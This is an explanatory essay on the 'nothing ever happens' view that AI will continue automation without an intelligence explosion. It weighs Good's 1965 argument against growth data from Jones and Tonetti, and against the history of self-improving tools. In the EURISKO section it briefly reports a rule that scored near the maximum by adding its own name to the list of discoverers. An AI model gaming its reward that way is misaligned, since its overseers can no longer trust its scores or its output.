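# The "nothing ever happens" view of AI: the case that automation will continue without an intelligence explosion

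## What the view claims

The "nothing ever happens" view of AI is the claim that AI will automate many more tasks, as earlier technology did, with no intelligence explosion and no sharp break in economic growth. A task is one unit of work within a job or production process, such as checking an invoice or reading an X-ray. Automation moves a task from human labour to machines or software, as when a spreadsheet adds up a column of figures that a clerk once added by hand. An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in AI capability, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster.

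Machines and software have taken over tasks for two centuries, and growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2% a year. The "nothing ever happens" view holds that AI will continue this pattern. Many people who work on AI instead expect that AI systems will soon take over AI research and that this will set off runaway progress.

### From a meme to a position on AI

The phrase began as a joke on the message board 4chan. Know Your Meme's *Nothing Ever Happens* traces it to the site's politics board in July 2014 at the latest, when an anonymous user complained that the world was boring and begged God to make something happen. It became the stock reply to "It's Happening", an older meme with which the same users greeted any sign of upheaval. The gambling came in later. In April 2024, after an Iranian threat against Israel, a user on Twitter posted an AI-generated picture of a man in a casino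 betting on "nothing ever happens", and The Daily Dot's *All in on the Nothing Ever Happens meme* credits that post with carrying the joke well beyond 4chan. (The poster later joked about being deep in debt.)

Traders on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, have bet money on the slogan. Mint's *What will Kevin Warsh do if America's economy breaks?* describes a 2026 contract on the betting platform Polymarket that returns around 30% if none of roughly a dozen events happens during the year. Buyers lose their whole stake if any of them does. In April 2026 the artist Sterling Crispin used the slogan as the name of a trading bot that only bets "No", as Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* reported. Blockworks' *Why investors should say 'no' more often* explains the slogan as a point about how steady markets and ordinary life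 remain despite constant dramatic headlines. Few of these people think that history has stopped.

AI had its own contract by September 2025. The terms, which Struct's *nothing ever happens ai edition* reproduces, listed five events, and "nothing" won if none of them occurred before the end of the year:

- *TIME* magazine naming AI its person of the year
- OpenAI's model GPT-5 scoring above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge
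- an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a score of at least 90% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems
- a score of at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles

In the latest trades on the page, "nothing" sold for 99.9 cents on the dollar. But the bet covers only one autumn, and none of its five events would have been an intelligence explosion. Three months without any of them is consistent with almost any opinion about the next ten years.

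Writers on AI have since applied the slogan to much longer periods, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. Some use it for a forecast that daily life will look normal until superhuman AI arrives and then change very suddenly. This forecast agrees with the "nothing ever happens" view only about the next few years, since it then predicts an intelligence explosion.

### Three versions

The slogan is false if it means literally that AI changes nothing. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to sceptics about runaway AI, lists some of the reasons in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). One is that the time horizon of leading models has doubled every three to four months since 2024. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Another reason is the proof of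 the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which an Anthropic mathematician found in November 2026 while working with Claude, the company's model.

A more careful version is that nothing departs from existing economic trends, chiefly the growth of output and of total factor productivity. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is the usual measure of technical progress. If a bakery turns out 3% more bread with the same staff and ovens, its total factor productivity has risen by 3%. In this version, AI keeps productivity rising at about its old pace because it now supplies the improvements that electric motors and computers supplied before. This excludes explosive growth, which is about ten times today's rate, or roughly 20% to 30% a year or more. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, while one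 growing at 25% doubles in just over three.

The view holds that nothing departs from trend, but the time horizon of AI models has a trend too, and at the pace since 2024 it multiplies eight- to sixteen-fold each year. Extending that trend for a few years gives a drastic forecast, even though it assumes only that things carry on as they are. The view is therefore not a neutral starting point, and someone who holds it has to give a reason for trusting the slow trend over the fast one or explain how both can continue together.

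The remaining version allows for more change. It holds that AI matters as much as electricity did but causes no runaway. Someone who holds it could expect AI to bring changes as large as electricity brought to factories and homes, abolish whole occupations, and add a percentage point to growth for a decade or two. This version is close to the position that AI is a "normal technology". It is harder to refute because it permits more. A lasting rise in growth from 2% to 3% would refute the trend version but not the electricity version.

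These two versions are the ones worth testing, because each has serious defenders and rules out outcomes that people would notice. Williams calls the attitude behind them "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics accept that AI capabilities are rising fast and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, but they doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among them.

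### Good's argument for an explosion

What both versions deny is the conclusion of an argument from 1965. Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, published it as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good was in favour of building the machine, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on having one early. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

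1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Its successor is a better designer again and can repeat the step, and so can the successor's successor. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

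The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Shorter quotations often drop this proviso, but Marcus gives it in full in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Good also thought that such a machine would more likely than not exist before 2000, a forecast that Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good* lists as a failure. The missed date counts against Good's judgment of timing but does not affect his argument, which is conditional on someone building the machine.

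The argument is weakest between its last two steps. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design a better one, but that ability doesn't determine how much better the new machine is or how long it takes to design. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design the second. If each later round takes half as long as the one before (six months, then three, and so on), infinitely many rounds fit within two years. If every round takes a year, progress is steady. If each round takes twice as long as the last, because the easy improvements have already been made, progress keeps slowing even though each machine is better than its maker. Good's premises are true in all three cases, but only the first is an explosion.

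Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up from its own feedback, even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. The halving case is an example if it doesn't depend on growth in either. A laboratory would show this kind of acceleration if it froze its hiring and its stock of chips and the gap between one AI model and the next still kept shrinking. If it doubled its chips every year instead, the added chips alone might explain the shrinking gap. A good part of the case for and against the view depends on the technical question of what it would take for AI research to keep accelerating without such additions.

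"Singularity" is a looser word that goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that technology seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. As *Is This the Singularity?* recounts, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the idea in 1993 and predicted self-improving, superhuman machines within thirty years. The word usually means a point at which technological change becomes so fast that nobody can predict life beyond it, including whether there will be paid work or human governments two years later. In some growth models, it has the stricter meaning of output becoming infinite in finite time, as the number of machine generations does in the halving case.

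In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both announced that the singularity had arrived, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang called such talk "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, fairly objects that the executives never defined the term. A singularity in the strict sense is easy to refute, because no real economy produces infinite output and a feedback loop in AI research would have to hit some limit. But showing that growth must eventually level off does not defend the "nothing ever happens" view, since the loop could still run for several years first and put machines far ahead of people, which is all that Good's argument requires.

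### What the other side believes

Sixty years on, Good's conclusion has grown into a larger set of expectations, which Williams calls the "superintelligence perspective" and divides into three claims. Imminent self-improvement is the claim that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better ones, and that this loop will greatly speed up AI progress. Imminent superintelligence is the claim that this will quickly yield systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Imminent transformation is the claim that superintelligence will remake the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade or unprecedented economic growth.

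The "nothing ever happens" view denies both that AI will soon improve itself rapidly and that it will soon transform the economy. People tend to accept or reject these claims together, but it is possible to hold one without the other. Someone might expect laboratories to automate their own research and models to improve at a startling rate, while hospitals, courts and power grids take decades to absorb the results. This person expects something like Good's intelligence explosion in an economy that still grows at 2% or 3% a year, and so agrees with half of the view. The reverse is also possible. If copies of merely competent AI systems did most of the world's work, output might grow explosively with human researchers still in charge of every advance in AI.

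Public debate focuses mostly on self-improvement. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), reports that nearly every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco centres on it, and doubts that this is the right discussion to have. This narrow focus makes the view harder to test, because evidence that AI is speeding up AI research bears directly on the claim about self-improvement but only indirectly on the claim about growth. Flat productivity figures are evidence about growth, but they don't rule out runaway self-improvement, which could be well under way in a laboratory before it showed up in the national accounts.

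Each of the three claims also combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Williams warns that even the strongest sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower than its proponents expect, superintelligence less even and less powerful, and transformation more gradual. They don't show that the direction is wrong. This is a problem for anyone who holds the "nothing ever happens" view without a time limit, since an intelligence explosion in 2060 would refute it as thoroughly as one in 2028. Arguments for delay support only the weaker claim that an explosion won't happen soon.

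### The basic argument

The case for the view, in its simplest form, has three steps:

1. Past automation produced no explosion.
2. AI is more automation.
3. So we should expect no explosion from AI.

This is an argument from experience, like expecting a bridge that has carried lorries for years to carry the next one, so its conclusion can be likely but not certain. Few people dispute the broad outline of its premise about economic history.

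Most of the disagreement is over the premise that AI is more automation. AI does move tasks from people to machines, but the conclusion follows only if AI also shares whatever kept looms, tractors and spreadsheets from setting off a runaway process. Good's argument gives a reason to doubt that it does, which is that AI, unlike a loom, may be able to design better versions of itself.

*Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to produce more iron, or railways hauled the materials for further railways. This is the historical norm. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and carry out the development of its own successor without human direction, which has never happened as far as anyone knows. According to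 the essay, there is ample evidence of weak recursion inside the AI companies in late 2026 and almost none of strong recursion. If that is correct, the record of past automation is a reasonable guide to AI. If strong recursion begins, that record would contain no precedent for whether an explosion follows.

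## Two centuries of automation and steady growth

The premise that past automation produced no explosion rests mainly on US data, which are good and go back to 1870. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who takes the prospect of very capable AI seriously, begins *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) with the steadiness of US growth, which he puts at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. The blog Conversable Economist, whose author helps edit the journal that published the article, describes the accompanying chart of income per person. Income fell sharply in the Great Depression and rebounded in the 1940s, but a straight line of 2% growth a year fits the whole period well. At that rate, income per person grows about twentyfold in 150 years.

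In the 1870s Thomas Edison was starting to experiment with electric light, and fifty years later electricity had transformed factories and cities. The combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet followed. Jones concludes that apparently none of these technologies changed the long-run growth rate.

The record of steady growth is limited to the industrial era and to countries at the technological frontier. Growth before about 1800 was far slower. Japan and China each grew much faster than 2% for decades, but mostly by adopting machines and methods that already existed elsewhere. AI has not visibly changed the trend so far. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that US output per hour grew by about 1.9% in 2025, just under its long-run average.

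### Computers and the productivity statistics

Computing is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a fast-improving technology must speed up the whole economy. According to Jones, an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, which means that computing power doubled about every two years for half a century. Jones remarks that nobody has become 100 million times more productive. An economy growing at 2% a year becomes about 2.7 times richer over the same period.

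In 1987 Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize in economics later that year for his work on growth, wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as Solow's paradox. US output per hour had grown by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, but its growth then slowed to about half that rate, just as companies were filling their offices with computers.

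The paradox ended in the mid-1990s, when output per hour again began to grow by nearly 3% a year. Economists gave computers much of the credit, but the boom faded after about a decade. Computers had eventually raised annual growth by a percentage point or so for ten years. The electricity version of the "nothing ever happens" view allows for a boost of that size, which is far below explosive growth.

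So much computing power had so little effect partly because businesses spend only a small share of their income on it. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income going to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became so much cheaper that businesses now spend a smaller share of their income on it even though they use vastly more. Meanwhile, the work around the computer stayed slow. In Jones's example, a machine can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Economists call such a task a weak link, meaning that production cannot do without it and that it limits total output however well the other tasks go.

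### What people predicted in the 1960s

Predictions that machines would soon do nearly everything are about as old as commercial computing. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. By 1985 computers could do payroll and play passable chess, but they could not reliably recognise a cup on a table.

A group of academics, writers and activists had gone further in March 1964, when they sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. One of the three revolutions was "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group expected it to give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while needing less and less human labour. They argued that jobs would no longer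 be a workable way to distribute income, and asked the government to guarantee everyone an income as a right.

US unemployment was then about 5%, and by 1969 it had fallen to 3.5%. The number of US payroll jobs outside farming rose from about 58 million in 1964 to more than 150 million by 2025. Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, when the memorandum's argument implied that it should take off.

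Simon was wrong about the technology but did not expect mass unemployment, and argued that people would keep working wherever they had a comparative advantage over machines. The memorandum's signatories were closer to right about the technology, at least in the sense that machines later took over much of the work people were doing in 1964, but they were wrong about what would follow. As elevator operators and typists disappeared, employers hired for other work. Huben Liu and colleagues, whose study Lewis (2025) summarises in *Real Work*, find that 20th-century technology consistently raised demand for occupations that required more education and paid better.

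By 1993 almost half of the US workforce used a computer keyboard (Quartz, 2026), and computers had displaced many workers in middle-skill jobs. The labour economist David Autor's explanation is that information was only an input to decisions, and expert employees kept making those decisions.

These failures are good evidence against the idea that rapid automation must quickly end employment. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if a machine could do any work a person can do. Simon forecast such a machine by 1985, but none existed by then, so no one could observe its effects.

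### How automation produced the growth

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also an economist at Stanford, estimate that automation accounts for most of US productivity growth since 1950. This suggests that automation matters a lot, even though growth has stayed steady as automation continued.

In their model, producing anything requires many tasks, and people or machines can do each one. People and machines each have their own productivity at each task, which changes at its own pace. A business gives each task to whichever is cheaper.

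Suppose that a clerk does a company's payroll for $1,000 a month and that a machine could do it for $1,500. The company keeps the clerk. The machine gets cheaper every year while the clerk's pay stays the same, so eventually the machine's cost falls to $1,000 and the company switches. It saves nothing at first, because the two cost the same, but it saves more as the machine gets cheaper. If the machine's cost keeps falling by 3.6% a year, it halves in roughly twenty years, and the company then saves about $500 a month compared with keeping the clerk.

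This is why Jones and Tonetti find that the switch adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. Productivity grows afterward because the task has moved from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines. The result depends on machines improving smoothly. If a machine first appeared on the market at $100 a month, it would save the company $900 at once. Similarly, a new AI model can be far cheaper than the worker it replaces as soon as it is released.

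It follows that growth in total factor productivity has two parts:

*productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × gap)*

The baseline is how much people improve at tasks, plus any gains that help people and machines alike. The gap is how much faster machines improve than people. This gap is multiplied by capital's share of income, the share that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software, because machines' faster improvement helps only with the tasks they already do.

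For US private business from 1950 to 2023, official statistics supply most of the numbers. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, and capital's share averaged 35%. (Income per person grew faster than 1.2% because workers also got more equipment and more schooling.) The baseline takes more work to find:

1. The statistics imply that labour became 2.3% more effective each year.
2. Some of this had nothing to do with people getting better at their tasks. As machines took over tasks, the same workforce could concentrate on the ones that remained.
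3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In their model that makes labour about 2.4% more effective, because the remaining tasks are weak links and extra hands on them are especially valuable.
4. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year, or practically nothing.

So nearly all of the 1.2% has to come from machines, and for 35% of the economy to produce it, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The baseline for people is near zero after the statistics take out the effect of better schooling. Jones and Tonetti argue that a graduate today, without a computer, is probably only a little better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

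The calculation assumes that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long division, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. The 3.6-point gap is a minimum, because the true gap is larger if the newly automated tasks used more labour than average.

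They then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. In this scenario, machines keep improving at their historical pace, but only at the tasks they already did then, so tractors get better but nobody automates payroll.

In this frozen economy, at least 87% of the later productivity growth disappears. As machine work gets cheaper, it makes up a shrinking share of total spending, and capital's share of income falls from about a third to almost zero instead of rising to 42%, as it actually did. The 3.6-point advantage then applies to almost none of the economy. In reality, total factor productivity rose by about 140% between 1950 and 2023. Without 87% of the annual growth, it would have risen by about 12%.

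The losses are smaller for single industries, where the freeze mostly starts in 1987, because a later start leaves less time for them to build up. The freeze removes 57% of productivity growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and in software, and 20% in computer manufacturing. In farming, where the freeze starts in 1950, it removes 28%.

### How far to trust the 87%

The headline figure is sensitive to its assumptions, and one of them is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another, and below one every input is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and also try other values. For private business they report the following:

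| Assumption | Machines' lead over people (points a year, at least) | Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| Elasticity 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| Elasticity 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | no figure |

When Jones and Tonetti presented the work in January 2026, they used an elasticity of 0.5 and their headline result was a loss of 134%, which means that productivity would have fallen after 1950. That is hard to believe, because the baseline would have to have shrunk by 0.9% a year for seven decades, as if people had steadily become worse at their work or businesses worse at organising it. The 87% figure comes from the March version of the paper. Jones and Tonetti issued another version in May, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog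 post from July, gives their elasticity as 0.2. By the March version's calculations, that would put the loss between 57% and 87%.

The last row of the table is the more serious problem. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as Jones and Tonetti estimate, the baseline rises to 1.1% a year, nearly all of the growth to be explained. Machines then need hardly any lead over people, and the minimum loss from freezing automation falls close to zero. Halving the rate in the January calculation, which used the higher elasticity, still left a loss of 45%, but both results depend heavily on how fast automation actually went.

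Jones and Tonetti got that estimate from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They asked it to list, for each industry, 100 or more essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then had it estimate what fraction of each task machines had taken over in a series of years. The average for private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

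Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and in the January version of their paper they described it as the key "weak link" in their results. They considered paying research assistants to comb the historical literature instead, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would show only how consistent the chatbot's answers are, not whether 55% is the right number for 1975, and it is not obvious what would show that. The result also depends on how one divides work into tasks. If "management of the factory" and windscreen fitting are each one line on the list, they count equally, and splitting management into ten lines would make the factory look much less automated.

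Some of the evidence for their account doesn't depend on the chatbot. Conventional statistics imply that capital in US private business became about 1% less effective each year after 1950, which is surprising given the advances in computing. Automation could explain the decline if businesses kept spreading their machines over more tasks, leaving less machinery for each one. Other explanations are possible, such as businesses using capital less well over time, but the decline is what one would expect from rapid automation.

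The frozen-economy scenario also unrealistically assumes that inventors would have kept improving the same machines at the same pace even though nobody could put machines to new uses. In reality, they would probably have turned to helping people do the remaining tasks better, recovering some of the lost growth. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would shift, and treat the exercise as a way of accounting for the past.

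There are several defensible estimates of how much growth came from automation, depending on what is counted. Jones and Tonetti put the share at zero if only the moment a task is automated counts. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, puts it at around half. Freezing automation in 1950 gives 87%. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies. If Apple counts as new only in its first year, new companies contribute very little, but if every company founded since 1900 counts, they contribute nearly everything. The safest reading is that automation was a major source of growth, and quite possibly the largest, without giving a precise percentage.

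### What it took to keep growth steady

This history supports the "nothing ever happens" view. If Jones and Tonetti's estimates are roughly right, machines have taken over more than two thirds of the tasks that people still did in 1950, while growth has stayed close to its trend. Automation didn't speed up in the computer age. Machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, and slightly less since 2000. Someone who expects AI to continue automation at that pace has good reason to expect growth to continue at its old pace.

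But the same estimates make it odd to say that AI is *only* more automation. They imply that steady 2% growth depended on businesses finding new work for machines, and that growth would have slowed drastically if they had stopped. In slides from May 2026, Jones raises the possibility that electricity, engines and semiconductors kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next great idea that holds it at 2% for a while longer. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible, and even under it AI would matter as much to growth as electrification did.

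Automation was not the only source of steady growth. Jones and John Fernald estimated in 2014 that up to 75% of US growth over the previous fifty years may have come from rising education and a rising share of effort going into research, neither of which can rise forever (abstract in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*). This figure overlaps with the 87%, because research produces better machines, so the two estimates are compatible. Together they suggest that 2% growth is not guaranteed, and that a forecast of unchanged growth assumes something new will replace the sources that are running out.

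The disagreement about AI can then be framed as whether machines will keep taking over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year or whether the rate will jump to 10% or 20%. Bayesian Investor expects a jump, arguing that AI systems now learn skills that carry over from one task to another, and predicts robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. That forecast is bold, but Bayesian Investor is right that the historical data could not have revealed such a change, because the series that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

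## Tools that helped to build better tools

Weak recursion, in which people use a technology to make better versions of it, has a long history. If it were enough to cause runaway improvement, it should have done so by now.

### Machine tools

A machine tool, such as a lathe, is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal. In the 1770s the English ironmaster John Wilkinson built one that bored cylinders accurately enough for James Watt's steam engine. One of the first Watt engines blew air into Wilkinson's own furnaces.

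Accurate tools helped even more directly to make more accurate ones. A screw-cutting lathe copies the spacing of its guiding screw onto the metal it cuts. Around 1800, mechanics such as Henry Maudslay could correct the errors in a new screw by hand, fit it to the lathe, and cut a more accurate one. In 1776 Watt's business partner was delighted with a fifty-inch cylinder that was inaccurate by less than the thickness of a shilling. By the 1850s Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, was demonstrating a device that could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch.

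Once parts fitted together well, extra accuracy was little use, and heat and wear made it harder to get. Lathes also didn't help design better lathes. Many later gains came from other fields. The steel that let lathes cut several times faster after 1900 came from experiments in heat treatment, and automatic control came from electronics.

### Compilers

A compiler is a program that translates instructions people can easily write into instructions a computer can run. IBM released the first widely used one in 1957, for the language Fortran. Programmers needed roughly a twentieth as many statements as before, and could spend some of the saved time on writing better compilers. They later wrote compilers in the languages those compilers translate, so a compiler could translate its own code.

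*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 blog post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, explains why an optimising compiler can't keep improving itself. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden runaway in AI capability.) Such a compiler makes a program run faster without changing what the program does. When it compiles its own code, it produces a faster compiler that makes exactly the same improvements, so a second pass gains nothing.

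Yudkowsky then considers a more favourable case, in which the compiler has a time limit and would find more improvements if it ran faster. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster. The extra speed adds another 4 percentage points on the second pass and 0.8 on the third, and the total speedup never exceeds 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the gains shrink towards zero even though every pass improves the compiler.

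People also kept doing the harder part of programming, which is working out what a program should do. That includes inventing the methods the next compiler will use.

### Software that designs chips

In 1971 Intel's engineers drew the company's first microprocessor, the 4004, largely by hand. It had about 2,300 transistors. Leading AI chips now have more than 100 billion, and nobody could lay them out without software that places the components, routes the wires and simulates the result. That software runs on earlier chips, so each generation of chips helps engineers design a more complicated one.

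This loop has run for half a century, so it is the best older case for someone who expects a runaway. It helped to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, but it didn't make the doublings speed up. Engineers still had to choose the overall design and check that it worked, and a finished design then took months to manufacture. Better layout software also couldn't provide the factories, and the machines that print the newest chips with extreme ultraviolet light took about three decades to develop.

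In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that most technologies arguably have some feedback, but that steady progress in older industries, including semiconductors, has needed ever more research effort. The feedback in these industries was too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

### EURISKO

A lathe or a compiler improves things by a method its makers set, but EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976, could revise the rules it used to make discoveries.

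Eurisko's predecessor, AM, started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred rules of thumb, such as looking for examples of any new concept. It reached arithmetic and prime numbers, but then began producing useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat concluded that rules about sets worked poorly for numbers, and that a program moving into a new subject needed to develop new rules for it.

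In EURISKO, rules could therefore work on other rules. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), describes one round:

1. A rule had often been useful, so a second rule proposed making a more general version of it.
2. EURISKO replaced an "and" in the first rule's conditions with an "or".
3. The new version looked relevant much more often, but turned out to be truly relevant no more often than the original.
4. EURISKO deleted the new version and added a rule against making that kind of change.

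The program had become slightly better at improving its own rules, which no lathe or compiler could do.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. After some 10,000 simulated battles, it arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most human players brought about twenty big ships. EURISKO's fleet won the US championship in 1981, and a new one won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat supervised the process. He read through the results each morning, weeded out bad rules and rewarded good ones, and he credited the 1981 win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

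The gains from new rules did not compound for long. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO found 200 interesting concepts, of which 11 were valuable new rules, but it found no powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat had also hoped it would make useful changes to its own control code, which decides what to work on next, but its attempts always caused bugs. One new rule reached almost the maximum score without doing anything useful, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising conjecture appeared.

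Lenat and Brown concede in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that discovering new rules was much harder than they had expected. This was partly because AM stored its concepts as code in Lisp, a programming language closely tied to mathematics, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful concept, while a small change to a rule written in Lisp almost always produced a useless one. Lenat got around this by designing a new language in which most small changes to a rule still made sense. EURISKO later added some useful terms to that language, but a person did the redesign that got the loop working.

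Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many AI researchers called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", and most often cited AM and EURISKO as evidence. Hall thinks they generalised too far from these failures. Evolution also works by modifying what already exists, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. The scientific community has kept learning for centuries, although each scientist can learn only so much. EURISKO began far below the ability of a human researcher, so its failure is weak evidence about a system that begins near that level.

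### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Engelbart

In a November 2008 blog post, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, noted that tools often help people improve other tools, which then help improve the first ones. Such cycles sometimes produce a burst of rapid mutual improvement, but the bursts usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

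Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better ones. It emerges only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to extend human thinking, including the thinking needed to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used any of them. If a head start in self-improving tools could produce a runaway advantage, this team was a good candidate to gain one.

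In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson observes that Engelbart's team did not seem to become radically productive by using its own tools, even at improving those tools. Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much, because a tool needs thousands of small insights to become effective, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why a small team of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would not.

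The comparison is somewhat unfair to Engelbart, who was not trying to outgrow the world. According to *Historic Firsts*, a page on the Engelbart website, the main aim was to build a prototype of the organisation of the future. Still, the team intended to use its tools to improve its tools, and Hanson wanted to test that part of the plan.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have advanced faster than the rest of the world, but thought the main reason was that people still did the thinking. A computer makes it much easier to cut and paste text than a typewriter does, but most of the work of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. Engelbart's team also got nearly all its technology from outside. If a group creates only 1%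 of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up that progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought a tool that was itself a mind, and could take over more and more of the world's intellectual work, would be "a different story".

Yudkowsky suggested that computers gave people perhaps a 10% advantage at various problems. Hanson was not persuaded, and asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that the relevant gain was the part used to make still better tools, and that office work contributes little to it. Neither had measured that part, and Yudkowsky's percentages were illustrations.

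Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, but they imply different things about AI. If Yudkowsky is right, the limit goes away once machines can do the thinking. If Hanson is right, a clever machine would still need the small insights of a large community, though a company running many thousands of copies of an AI system might supply some of that community itself.

Yudkowsky also gave a reason not to extrapolate from loops that fade out. In the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942, the growth of the reaction depended on how many more atoms each splitting uranium atom caused to split, on average. The reaction would have died away at 0.9994, but the physicists reached 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact, because a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. But *Recursive Criticality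 of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold for AI research.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a related argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and it puts numbers on Yudkowsky's point about human thinking. Suppose that designing a new machine takes people 100 days, and that a tool can take over 80 days' worth of the work. If the tool does its part ten times as fast as people, the project takes 28 days. If the tool is instant, people still need their 20 days, so the project goes five times as fast as before. No improvement to the tool can raise that figure. In general:

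*speed-up = 1 ÷ (human share + tool's share ÷ tool's speed)*

The two shares are fractions of the original work and add up to one. The tool's speed is a multiple of human speed.

| Share of the work the tool takes over | Speed-up if the tool is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if it is 100 times as fast | Cap, with an instant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
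| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

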